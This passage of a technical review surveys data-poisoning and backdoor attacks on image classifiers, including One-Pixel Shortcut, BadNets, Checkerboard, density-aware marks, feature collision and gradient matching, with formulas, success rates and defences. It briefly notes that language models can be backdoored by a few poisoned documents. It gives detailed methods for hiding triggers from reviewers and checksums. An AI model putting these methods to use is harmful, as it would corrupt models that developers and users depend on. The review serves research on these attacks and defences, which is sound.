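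In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues found that the separate patterns correlate with the labels, although Huang and colleagues had thought there was no explicit correlation. Sandoval-Segura's team subtracted the clean images from the altered ones and trained a linear classifier on the noise that remained, and it identified the class of every pattern. The same kind of classifier got only 53.88% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images right, and *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports a similar 46.53%. A network trained on the altered images can therefore fit the labels using the patterns, which a linear model can learn to classify, instead of the objects, which a linear model classifies poorly.

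*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs the noise using only linear classifiers. But noise doesn't have to be linearly separable to be harmful. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found one harmful type that a linear classifier could sort with only 39.58% accuracy, making it harder to separate than the clean images.

Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, did without optimisation altogether. They used "adversarial shortcut" for any class-specific change that keeps a network from learning the content, and tested three:

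- Pixel patterns set a random selection of colour values to full brightness, with a different selection for each class. At one setting this changed about 22 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.
- Watermarks laid the number of the class over the image in half-transparent handwritten digits.
- Brightness changes lightened or darkened overlapping squares by 10%, in the same places for all images of a class.

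Each of the three limited a ResNet-18 to about 40% accuracy or less on clean CIFAR-10 test images. Evtimov and colleagues trained for only 50 epochs, and their network reached little more than 70% on unaltered data, so the drop is smaller than a comparison with the 94% in other papers would suggest. The pixel patterns also worked on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. The network fitted up to 90% of the altered training images but stayed below 30% on clean ones, compared with more than 50% after ordinary training.

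### One-Pixel Shortcut

Wu and colleagues reduced the pattern to a single pixel. For each class, their program considers all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image and eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or at the maximum. That makes 8,192 candidates. For every candidate it works out how much the pixel would change in each image of the class, adding the differences in the three colours, and computes

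score = mean change / variance of the change.

The program then applies the highest-scoring candidate to every image of the class. A candidate that changes the pixel by 2.0 on average with a variance of 0.1 scores 20, while one with a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 0.4 scores 6. The rule therefore favours changes that are both large and consistent, as theories of shortcut learning would predict. The search doesn't use a network and took about 30 seconds, compared with half an hour for error-minimising noise.

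Wu and colleagues trained six networks on clean images, images with error-minimising noise, and images with the one-pixel marks. The table gives each network's accuracy (in percent) on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

| Network | Clean | One pixel | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 70.27 | 22.19 | 26.98 |
| CVT-7-4 | 87.46 | 18.21 | 27.60 |
| CCT-7-3×1 | 88.98 | 17.95 | 27.06 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10 | 11.45 | 23.72 |
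| ResNet-18 | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08 | 12.76 | 23.96 |

With ten classes, guessing would give 10%. The pixel affected CVT and CCT, two small vision transformers, about as badly as it affected the convolutional networks. Some researchers had expected these transformers to be less sensitive to differences between training and test data because they compare distant parts of an image directly. Six versions of WideResNet, with between 0.37 and 145.84 million parameters, scored from 14.74% to 21.75%, and the larger ones did not do consistently better.

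The method also worked on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from 100 classes of ImageNet.

| Network | Clean | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.18 | 9.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 64.26 | 10.38 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.14 | 11.48 |

Guessing among 100 classes would give 1% accuracy, so these networks had kept more of their ability than it appears from the figures. Still, the result weakens Alberti and colleagues' preliminary conclusion that large images would require more than one pixel. They had chosen their pixel at random and marked a single class.

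The search explains part of the difference. When Wu and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 class a random position and colour, ResNet-18 averaged 50.67% accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. Position mattered more than colour. Accuracy was 46.22% when each class had a fixed position and random colours, but 85.34% when each class had a fixed colour and the position varied from image to image, perhaps because a pixel of the same colour can easily occur somewhere in an ordinary photograph. An attacker doesn't need the whole data set for the search, since marks found using 1% of the images still reduced accuracy to 32.87%.

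Wu and colleagues tested whether the network was using the marks, since low accuracy on clean images doesn't prove this by itself. They moved the marks to other images at random and counted how often the network named the class that the mark came from. A ResNet-18 trained on the marked images did so 72.43% of the time, compared with 9.82% for one trained on clean images, which is about chance. The equivalent figure for error-minimising noise was 48.97%.

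The true reliance on the pixel may be higher than 72.43%, because the mark usually had a somewhat different colour on its new image. According to their formula, Wu and colleagues transferred the difference between the altered and the original pixel, which was then added to a new background colour. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) describes a related test for class patterns. If a network relies entirely on the pattern, its accuracy should be 100% on test images with their own class's pattern and 0% on images with another class's pattern. The paper reports that the presence of a pattern determined the predictions.

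A network trained on the one-pixel data can still learn a little about the objects, as in the worked example, but it hardly uses what it learned. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on this data, kept all its layers except the last, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. At its best, this network classified 47.70% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 35.97% for a network whose other layers were random. Wu and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that the networks captured nothing but the altered pixels.

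It is less clear why gradient descent settles on the pixel in a deep network. Wu and colleagues measured how far the parameters had moved from their starting values when training accuracy first reached 90%, and found that they had moved much less with the marks than with clean data. They infer that the pixel is the nearest solution and that training stops there. Truong and Truong argue that shortcuts require larger weights than object features do, so weight decay, a standard setting that steadily shrinks the weights, can eventually move a network away from a shortcut. The two papers measure different things at different times and may both be right. But Truong and Truong also justify one assumption by saying that the shortcut has the *smaller* weights, which contradicts their own definition.

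Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean images and then on the marked ones, and report that it still ended up relying on the marks. This is hard to explain by starvation alone, because the network could already recognise the objects and so had little error left for the pixel to remove. However, the paper doesn't give the network's accuracy or the learning rate, and a high rate could have erased much of the earlier learning.

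### Augmentation and adversarial training

The standard training in these experiments already included random flips and crops, which Alberti and colleagues had suggested as a defence. Wu and colleagues also tried three stronger kinds of augmentation. Mixup blends two images and their labels, Cutout blanks out a random square, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions such as rotations and colour changes. Wu and colleagues combined some of these with adversarial training, which alters each training image to fool the network and then trains the network on the altered version so that it learns to resist such changes. The alterations stayed within an L-infinity limit of 8/255. All figures are for ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

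| Training method | Clean | One pixel | Error-minimising noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 | 16.67 |
| Mixup | 94.75 | 33.13 | 38.18 | 23.23 |
| Cutout | 94.77 | 61.68 | 25.83 | 24.38 |
| RandAugment | 94.91 | 71.18 | 51.66 | 39.62 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86 | 79.70 | 36.26 | 33.85 |
| Adversarial | 82.72 | 11.08 | 83.02 | 10.61 |
| Adversarial and Mixup | 87.90 | 10.97 | 86.71 | 13.77 |
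| Adversarial and Cutout | 84.58 | 24.60 | 84.24 | 23.78 |
| Adversarial and RandAugment | 85.50 | 44.86 | 85.06 | 46.23 |

The paper's table shows that RandAugment and Cutout together brought accuracy back to 79.70%, although its abstract says that strong augmentation could not erase the one-pixel mark. Cutout sometimes covers the pixel, and RandAugment moves or recolours it. Either change creates exceptions to the link between the pixel and the label, which force the network to learn from the object.

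Adversarial training completely removes the effect of error-minimising noise but doesn't counter the single-pixel edit. According to *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), it defeats the noise by altering the images to raise the loss, which restores the error that the noise had removed. It fails against the pixel because an alteration of at most 8 steps out of 255 can't hide a pixel that someone has set to an extreme colour. The alterations can blur faint details of the object, though, which may be why accuracy was even lower than with standard training.

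An L2 limit helps test this explanation because the algorithm can put the entire permitted change into one pixel. Changing all three values of a pixel from one extreme to the other has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73.

| L2 limit in adversarial training | Clean | One pixel | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.68 | 43.26 | 71.00 |
| 1 | 82.58 | 50.29 | 81.75 |
| 2 | 73.45 | 73.70 | 74.51 |

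Only the limit of 2 is large enough to undo any possible one-pixel change, and with this limit the network did as well on marked data as on clean data. However, this limit lowered accuracy by about 20 points even when nobody had tampered with the images.

An attacker can also counter augmentation by changing more pixels. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy with up to four altered pixels per class.

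| Altered pixels | Standard | Mixup | Cutout | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.01 | 94.75 | 94.77 | 94.91 |
| 1 | 15.56 | 33.13 | 61.68 | 71.18 |
| 2 | 15.24 | 9.99 | 39.99 | 46.45 |
| 3 | 9.74 | 9.94 | 25.42 | 34.66 |
| 4 | 9.71 | 10.02 | 20.15 | 33.51 |

Adding a second pixel strengthens the attack against all three augmentations more than adding any later pixel does, as expected if the augmentations work by hiding or distorting single pixels. More pixels are also easier to see.

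### Marking every class or only one

Wu and colleagues' results don't carry over directly to Alberti and colleagues' experiment, because Wu and colleagues marked all ten classes. Their network could bring its training loss close to zero without recognising any objects. When only the airplanes are marked, as in Alberti and colleagues' experiment, a network still has to tell frogs from trucks by their content, so it learns a full set of object features for the other nine classes and uses the pixel for airplanes.

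Huang and colleagues tested this case by adding error-minimising noise to all the bird images in the CIFAR-10 training set and leaving the other nine classes clean. When all the bird images shared one noise pattern, the trained network misclassified almost all clean birds but recognised the other classes about as well as before. The network in the one-pixel experiment likewise misclassified clean images of class A.

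In another test, Huang and colleagues added noisy ship images to CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The network's accuracy on clean ships reached 60% early in training and later collapsed. They suspect that ships share features with some of the other classes. If so, a network can learn a lot about the marked class from similar classes and still stop using what it learned once the noise becomes the easier cue.

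A network that can't recognise a class without its mark won't necessarily assign that class to other images carrying the mark. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding class patterns to clean test images of other classes and counting how often the network gave the pattern's class. With error-minimising noise, the success rate reached about 75% only when at least 80% of the training images had been altered. Noise that raises the loss reached that rate with 20% altered. Huang and colleagues suggest that such noise makes images harder to classify, so training focuses more on them and the network learns more of the pattern. An attacker therefore can't infer from a low score on clean images, such as the 15.56% for One-Pixel Shortcut, how well the same pixel would work as a trigger.

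## How few records, and how faint a mark, are enough?

Alberti and colleagues marked every airplane in the training set. Marking only some of them takes less work and makes a better backdoor, because the network also trains on unmarked airplanes and so learns both their shapes and the mark.

When an attacker marks fewer images and keeps their labels correct, the network may barely learn the mark. It can already recognise a marked airplane labelled "airplane" by its shape, so training does little to strengthen its response to the mark, an effect called gradient starvation. If a marked frog is labelled "airplane", the network can fit that label only by using the mark or memorising the picture. Attacks that change labels therefore tend to need fewer records or fainter marks, but they leave wrong labels for a reviewer to find.

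### The trigger function

A trigger function μ turns any image x into its marked version μ(x). In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) pair it with a second function, ν, which gives the label that the attacker wants. A backdoored model f then has to meet two conditions:

f(x) = y for ordinary images, and f(μ(x)) = ν(x, y) for marked ones.

In the simplest case, ν returns the same target class for every image.

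Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences. They write the trigger function as

μ(x) = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ [(1 − α)x + αp]

where ⊙ multiplies two images value by value. The mask m is 1 where the image stays as it was and 0 where the mark goes, p contains the mark's colours, and α sets how strongly the mark covers what was there. For the mark that Alberti and colleagues used, m is 0 at a single blue value, p is 0 there and α is 1. If α were 0.5, a blue value of 200 would fall to 100 instead of 0. Theoretical papers often use a simpler version, μ(x) = x + αv, in which v is a fixed pattern and α can be any size.

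A small poison fraction and a small strength α both help the attacker stay hidden. But reducing either one gives the network less to learn from, so an attacker who lowers one usually has to raise the other. Readers comparing papers also have to check whether the fraction is of the whole training set or of one class. In CIFAR-10, 500 marked airplanes are 1% of the training images but 10% of the airplanes.

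### Backdoors with a single pixel

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested a one-pixel trigger in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoor attacks of this kind. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a standard convolutional network that classified 99.5% of the images correctly. The trigger was a bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They copied some training images, added the pixel to the copies, mislabelled them and put them into the training set alongside the originals.

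The experiments covered all 90 ways of making one digit pass for another. The error rate on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the marked digits. In a harder version, the mark had to make the network label every digit as the next one, so the network still had to recognize the digit. It gave the intended wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

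The network in this experiment used average pooling twice, which Alberti and colleagues had expected to remove a one-pixel mark. Pooling didn't help here, probably because a layer of filters came before the first pooling step. Gu and colleagues found that some of these filters were dedicated to detecting the trigger.

These results leave open how little tampering is enough. Gu and colleagues report success when marked copies made up 10% of the training set, a large share. They were also modelling a dishonest company that trains the network for a customer, so they could adjust the training settings, and in some cases had to. The digit images also made the task easier, because the corner pixel is dark in every original and a bright one there can only be the trigger.

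Pang and colleagues later concluded from their comparisons that "one-pixel triggers often suffice", with success rates above 95%. Their attacker also controls the training, and minimises

loss on marked images with the target label + λ × loss on clean images with their true labels

where λ sets how much accuracy on clean images matters. Somebody who can only edit stored files has no such control over the balance.

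Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added a one-pixel backdoor to a ResNet-18 that could already sort full-sized ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, by training it for five more epochs. Afterwards it labelled 99% of the photographs containing the pixel as "hen", up from 0%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 69.1% to 68.9%.

In this attack, the attacker tampers with the part of the training program that computes the loss. While the program runs, the altered code makes marked copies of the images being processed, computes a second loss for them, and keeps adjusting the weights of the two losses so that the network learns both tasks. The stored images are unchanged, so a checksum of the files would not detect the attack.

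The experiment shows that an ordinary network can detect one pixel in a large photograph and still do its normal work almost as well as before. Like One-Pixel Shortcut, it is evidence against the idea that large images require more than one altered pixel. It doesn't show that an attacker could get the same result by editing a small share of the files, because the malicious code supplied fresh marked images throughout training and set the balance between the losses. An attacker who only edits files can do neither. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also used the single pixel only on pretrained networks. When they trained an ImageNet network from scratch, they used a nine-pixel pattern.

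The attacker needs to know roughly what the images look like. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that white pixels don't work as triggers in photographs of the Arctic, because white pixels occur naturally in them.

### Fewer records, stronger mark

Faint marks spread over a whole image also worked early on. Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, added barely visible patterns to images and gave the altered images the target label. When these images made up about 1% of the training data, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and the network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. But a result at one fraction doesn't show how much stronger the mark must be when fewer records carry it.

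*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives this relationship for two classes of data, each forming a bell-shaped cloud. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, adds αv to each record and gives it the other class's label.

Suppose first that the model is linear, so that its score is a weighted sum of the input values. Training then tilts the weights towards the mark by an amount proportional to πα, the share of marked records times the size of the shift. A marked test input has moved by α in the same direction, so its score changes in proportion to

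πα × α = πα².

To keep this effect constant, α has to grow as 1/√π, so with 100 times fewer records, the mark must be 10 times as strong. The same law applies to a large network that trains in the "lazy" regime, where training changes the weights on its internal features but barely changes the features themselves.

Most modern networks do change their features during training. Seddik and Seddik represent this by adding a squared term to the score, (β/2)(u·x)², where u is a direction that the model can learn and β is the weight of the term. They let u line up with the mark. Training then gives β a size proportional to πα². The marked test input contributes another α² when the model squares its shift, so the effect is proportional to

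πα² × α² = πα⁴.

Now α only has to grow as 1/π^(1/4), so with 100 times fewer records, the mark only has to be 3.2 times as strong. The squared term hardly responds to small natural variations but responds strongly to the mark.

The table applies their formulas for small fractions to two classes that a clean model separates with 93.3% accuracy. It gives the mark strength needed for 90% attack success, in standard deviations of the clean data along the mark's direction.

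| Share of one class altered | Linear model | Model that learns the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

A mark of six standard deviations can be invisible in a direction where clean images hardly vary. Neither model reaches 100% success, however strong the mark is. With these numbers, the limit for small fractions is 98.5%, because random variation in the images sometimes outweighs the mark.

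The formulas also show why the accuracy looks normal. One class loses about as much accuracy as the other gains, so the average barely changes. A developer who checked each class separately could see the shift, but in this example altering 1% of a class moves each class's accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

Seddik and Seddik tested the two laws on artificial data and three image collections, including ships and birds from CIFAR-10, with between 1% and 36% of a class altered. The slopes were close to the predicted 1/2 and 1/4. But for the image collections they used artificial data points drawn to match the average and spread of the real pictures, so this test provides little evidence about photographs. Their comparison of the same network trained with fixed features and with learned ones is more persuasive. A weaker mark was enough when the network learned its features, at every fraction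 they tried.

They connect their result to language models, which can learn a backdoor from a nearly constant number of poisoned documents however much clean text there is. But under their law, if the clean data grow tenfold and the number of poisoned records stays the same, the mark has to become 1.8 times as strong.

### When a stronger mark works less well

An attacker can use a trigger at one strength in the training data and at another when setting off the backdoor. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) fix the trigger's strength at test time, as it would be if the trigger were a sticker of a certain size, and vary the training strength α. They find that the attack works best at a moderate α and becomes less effective as α rises further.

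They also study two bell-shaped clouds and a linear model, and allow for a limited number of training records. For a squared loss, the weight that the model puts on the mark is approximately

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C depend on the data and the poison fraction but not on α. A very weak mark leaves almost no trace. As it gets stronger, the weight rises until α = √(B/C). Past this point the marked records are so easy to classify that a small weight is enough to fit them, and the model has no reason to learn a larger one. A test mark of fixed size then has less effect.

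This differs from Seddik and Seddik's finding that a stronger mark is always at least as good, because they use the same strength in training and testing. If the test strength is also α, the effect on the score is αh(α), which keeps rising towards a limit. The table shows both cases, each as a percentage of its own maximum.

| Training strength, relative to the best value | Effect of a fixed test mark | Effect when the test mark is equally strong |
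|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 20% | 99% |

The square-root law also follows from this formula. When the poison fraction is small, A and C are both proportional to it. As the fraction falls, the best training strength therefore grows as one over the square root of the fraction, and the weight at that strength shrinks in proportion to the square root.

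In Flynn and colleagues' formula, the pattern v that does the most damage for a given α is the direction in which the clean data vary least, because a shift of a given size stands out more where there is less natural variation. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, since it measures the mark in standard deviations. In their text, they instead write that directions with large variation are easier for the attacker, but this seems to be a slip.

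The experiments support the theory's main predictions. Flynn and colleagues used airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, marked and relabelled 5% of the training images, and averaged 25 runs of a ResNet-18. With a 2-by-2-pixel mark in a corner, the attack worked best when the mark used in training was moderately strong, and less well when it was stronger. Accuracy on clean images rose as the mark got stronger. In a separate test of different patterns at one strength, the attack worked best in directions with little variation. The image experiments used only one poison fraction, so they don't test how the best strength changes with fewer marked records.

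### Checkerboard: a faint mark on twenty images

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so photographs vary least in patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turn this observation into a clean-label attack called *Checkerboard*. They want the pattern that shifts images furthest relative to their natural variation. Calculating it exactly would require the training data, so they assume only that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The task then becomes to choose a value gᵢ between −1 and 1 for each pixel so as to maximise

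λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

where the first sum covers every pair of pixels that are next to each other, horizontally or vertically, and λ and β are positive constants. The first sum is largest when all neighbours have opposite extreme values, and the second when every value is extreme. A checkerboard achieves both:

g = (−1)^(row + column).

The attacker brightens half the pixels by a small amount and darkens the other half by the same amount, changing red, green and blue equally. On CIFAR-10 the amount was 10/255. Ignoring values that hit the limits of the scale, this edit has an L0 size of 3,072, an L-infinity size of 0.039 and an L2 size of 2.17.

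The attack alters data in place. The attacker replaces randomly chosen images of the target class with marked versions and leaves their labels unchanged. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four altered data sets and averaged the results of five runs. CelebA-8 contains photographs of faces, and IN-100 contains 100 classes from ImageNet.

| Data set | Images altered | Share of all images | Share of target class | Strength | Attack success |
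|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 10/255 | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 10/255 | 96.39% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.04% | 10/255 | 100% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 16/255 | 83.76% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of normal on all four. The pattern's success rate was at most 5.20% in networks trained on clean data, so the other networks must have learned the response from the altered images.

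A reviewer who draws 100 images at random from the CIFAR-10 training set has a 96% chance of seeing none of the 20 altered ones. The 0.4% result on IN-100 is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker had to alter 40% of the target class. Anyone who looked through that class would see many altered images, although they might not notice the alterations.

Twenty images is a small number even for a clean-label attack. With as many images and the same limit on strength, Barni and colleagues' wave pattern succeeded 0.36% of the time on CIFAR-10.

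Yang and colleagues also compared patterns at the same strength, again on 20 CIFAR-10 images. They based two of the patterns on measured statistics of the training images instead of the assumption about neighbouring pixels.

| Pattern | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Random black and white pixels | 4.15% |
| Calculated from the data, any colours | 10.23% |
| Checkerboard with squares of 2 by 2 pixels | 33.93% |
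| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Calculated from the data, brightness only | 93.48% |
| Checkerboard with single-pixel squares | 95.72% |

The comparison only partly supports the low-variance theory. Fine alternating patterns did well, as the theory predicts. But the "any colours" pattern, which came from maximising the theory's measure on the real data, failed almost completely until Yang and colleagues restricted it to changes in brightness. The two kinds of stripes are equally good under the assumption about neighbours, yet their success rates differ by more than 25 points. So a pattern has to be easy for the network to pick up as well as rare in clean images.

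Some of the CIFAR-10 results are stronger than the power laws suggest. A single altered image out of 50,000 gave 74.41% success. When the attacker raised the test strength to 15/255 and left the training image as it was, success reached 95.87%, about the same as with 20 images and a test strength of 10/255. With one-twentieth as many altered images, the attacker therefore needed a mark only 1.5 times as strong at test time. With the training strength fixed, Seddik and Seddik's small-fraction formulas give a factor of about 4.5 for a model that learns the feature and 20 for a linear one. Their theory assumes unlimited data, in which one record in 50,000 has almost no weight. A real network trains on the same image in every epoch and may learn far more from it.

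On IN-100, the number of images mattered more than the laws predict. Cutting it by 12%, from 520 to 460, lowered success from 83.76% to 59.23%. Judging by the other results, making the mark 18% weaker would have lowered success about as much. Under the square-root law, the cut should have had only the effect of making the mark 6% weaker, and under the fourth-root law even less. The laws describe relabelled data with two classes, so they may not apply to a clean-label attack on 100 classes.

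The attack's success also depends on the type of network. With 20 altered images, a DenseNet-121 gave the attacker's label 98.83% of the time, compared with 35.77% for a small vision transformer, ViT-Small. Altering 100 images raised ViT-Small's rate to 53.58%.

An attacker who wants the mark to survive image processing also has to alter more records. Strong blurring reduced the CIFAR-10 success rate to almost zero, because it averages out differences between neighbouring pixels. Yang and colleagues raised it to between 51% and 71% by using 2-by-2-pixel squares, but they marked 100 images instead of 20.

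### Putting marked images where clean ones are rare

The attacks so far add the same mark to every image. Wang, Li and Wong (2026) compute a different one for each image in *DSA*, short for density-aware sample-specific attack. They start from what an ideal classifier would learn from poisoned data. Let p(x) be how common an image x is among clean images, q(x) how common it is among marked ones, and ρ the poison fraction. If a clean classifier would give x no chance of belonging to the target class, the poisoned one gives it the probability

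ρq(x) / [(1 − ρ)p(x) + ρq(x)].

The target class becomes the more likely answer for an image x when ρq(x) exceeds (1 − ρ)p(x), where ρ is the fraction of the data that is poisoned, and q(x) and p(x) are how common x is among marked and clean images. With 1% of the data poisoned, x must be more than 99 times as common among marked images as among clean ones, and with 0.5%, more than 199 times. The attack therefore works best when the mark moves images to where clean ones are rare, which also keeps the backdoor from changing the answers on clean images. This also explains why one bright pixel worked so well on handwritten digits, where no clean image had it.

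Wang and colleagues alternate between training two networks. One produces the marks, and the other estimates how rare each marked image would be among clean ones. No colour value may change by more than 4/255. The attacker then replaces randomly chosen training images with their marked versions and gives them all the target label, so this attack leaves wrong labels in the data.

The table compares attack success on CIFAR-10 with that of four older methods, which also change labels.

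| Mark | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, as in *BadNets* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 100% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| Hidden signal, different for each image | 98.1% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| Slightly coarser colours | 98.3% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| Density-aware mark | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

The visible patch remained just as effective when the fraction of altered records fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% that Gu and colleagues reported for their digits. Two of the faint marks lost much or most of their effect, but two others stayed effective, so how faint a mark can be depends heavily on its pattern. The density-aware mark succeeded between 97.8% and 100% of the time across four data sets and all three fractions, and a mark that changes only fine detail succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10.

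It also remained more effective than the others after a defender retrained the network on a small set of clean images. On CIFAR-10, between 60.2% and 87.8% of attacks still succeeded, compared with at most 13.8% for any other method. Wang and colleagues put the advantage at 50 to 85 points across all data sets, but the gaps in their table range from about 30 points to almost 100. They attribute the advantage to the placement of the marked images in regions where clean images are rare, so retraining on clean images teaches the network little about those regions.

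Another possible explanation is that some marks fool even an untampered network, because the procedure that produces them also rewards those that already push a clean classifier towards the target class. That would be evasion, and retraining on clean images would do little to stop it. Yang and colleagues ruled this out for the checkerboard by testing it on clean networks. The main results for the density-aware attack include no such test, so they don't show how much of its success depends on the poisoned records.

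## Can altered data do harm without a mark that is shown later?

Targeted and indiscriminate poisoning need no trigger, because the altered training data cause the harm on their own. They suit an attacker who can't alter the input when the model is used. For example, a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email can't edit that email to add a trigger.

### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) presents a targeted attack called feature collision, which uses two photographs. The target, t, is the photograph the attacker wants the model to misclassify, such as one of a fish. The base, b, is an ordinary photograph from the class the attacker wants as the answer, such as a dog. The attacker alters only the dog photograph, until the network processes it in almost the same way as the fish photograph.

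Just before its last layer, a network has turned an image x into a list of numbers, f(x), which the last layer converts into a score for each class. The attacker looks for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is the squared distance between x and the fish in this internal representation. Reducing it pulls the altered image towards the fish. The second term is the squared distance between x and the dog in pixel values, so reducing it keeps the altered image looking like the original dog. β sets the balance between the two terms. If β were 0, the fish photograph would be a perfect solution, but a reviewer would notice it among the dogs. Both terms can be small at once because a photograph contains so many values. Changing each one by a step or two barely affects its appearance, but the effects on f(x) add up.

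A reviewer who checks the altered image sees a dog labelled "dog" and has no reason to object. According to *SAGE*, 48 professional annotators who inspected the results of 16 attacks missed over 86% of the images with altered content and correct labels. The attack also depends on the label being correct. An untampered network would classify the altered dog as a fish, so training has to move the boundary between the classes until the image is on the dog side. The real fish lies at almost the same point, so it ends up on that side too. If the reviewer had relabelled the image as a fish, the boundary would have stayed where it was.

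Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, in which a developer takes someone else's trained network and retrains only its last layer for a new task. They used 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish, plus one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always succeeded. The network's accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The success rate was still 100% when no colour value could change by more than 2/255.

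These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the network and its parameters. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for only 1,801 training images, so training could fit every image, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues caution that 100% success isn't generally possible in transfer learning. They added the poisoned image to the training set instead of overwriting an existing one, but an attacker could use the same method to alter an image in place.

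### Why one image is not enough when every layer changes

When training can change every layer, the network can also fit the altered image by changing its early layers. Shafahi and colleagues tried to make a small network misclassify an airplane from CIFAR-10 as a frog by training it on one altered image of a frog. The early layers changed so that the altered frog no longer resembled the airplane internally. The boundary between the classes hardly moved, and the airplane kept its correct label.

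One attack altered many different base images and blended a faint copy of the target image into each. With 50 altered images and a copy at 30% opacity, it made a network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It succeeded against 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the airplanes the network had been least sure about.

Fifty images are only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but a copy at 30% opacity can shift a colour value by up to 76 steps out of 255, more than nine times the common limit of 8. The network also started from pretrained weights and trained for only ten more epochs, so this experiment doesn't show that the attack works on a network trained from scratch.

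### Gradient matching

To find the best alteration for a network trained from scratch, an attacker would have to work out how each possible change would affect the entire training run. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximated this by simulating a few training steps at a time, and was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. However, it required a lot of computation, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues put at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs of ordinary training in *Witches' Brew* (2020).

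Geiping and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, gradient matching. If an attacker could put the target into the training set with the wrong label, training would adjust the network's parameters to fit that label. Call the gradient of the loss for this mislabelled target g_t. The attacker can't insert the target, but can alter other images so that their combined gradient, g_p, points in nearly the same direction. The attack therefore minimises

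1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A small gradient-descent step of size α on the altered images changes the loss on the mislabelled target by about −α(g_t · g_p). If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine is 0.2, a step of 0.1 lowers that loss by about 0.02. Over many such steps, the network gradually learns to classify one particular fish as a dog, even though the dog images it trains on are correctly labelled.

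The attacker computes the alterations using one trained network and hopes that the gradients will also align in the victim's network, which starts from different random parameters. Randomly shifting, cropping and flipping the images during this computation raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 32.5% to 91.25% against a victim who also used such augmentation.

Gradient matching alters existing training images in place and keeps their labels. Geiping and colleagues compared it with older methods by altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 16/255 and training a ResNet-18 from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, *MetaPoison* 42.5% and feature collision 1.25%. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 after altering 0.05% of the images by at most 8/255.

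The attack is less reliable when the attacker doesn't know the type of network. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, images altered for a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that network but only 8% of the time against a VGG-11. Preparing the images on several types of network at once raised the VGG-11 figure to 35%. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded an altered ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing how. The model ranked the wrong answer first in one run out of five and among its top five answers in all five, but they tested only one target and allowed changes of up to 32/255.

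### How the two attacks fare in recent tests

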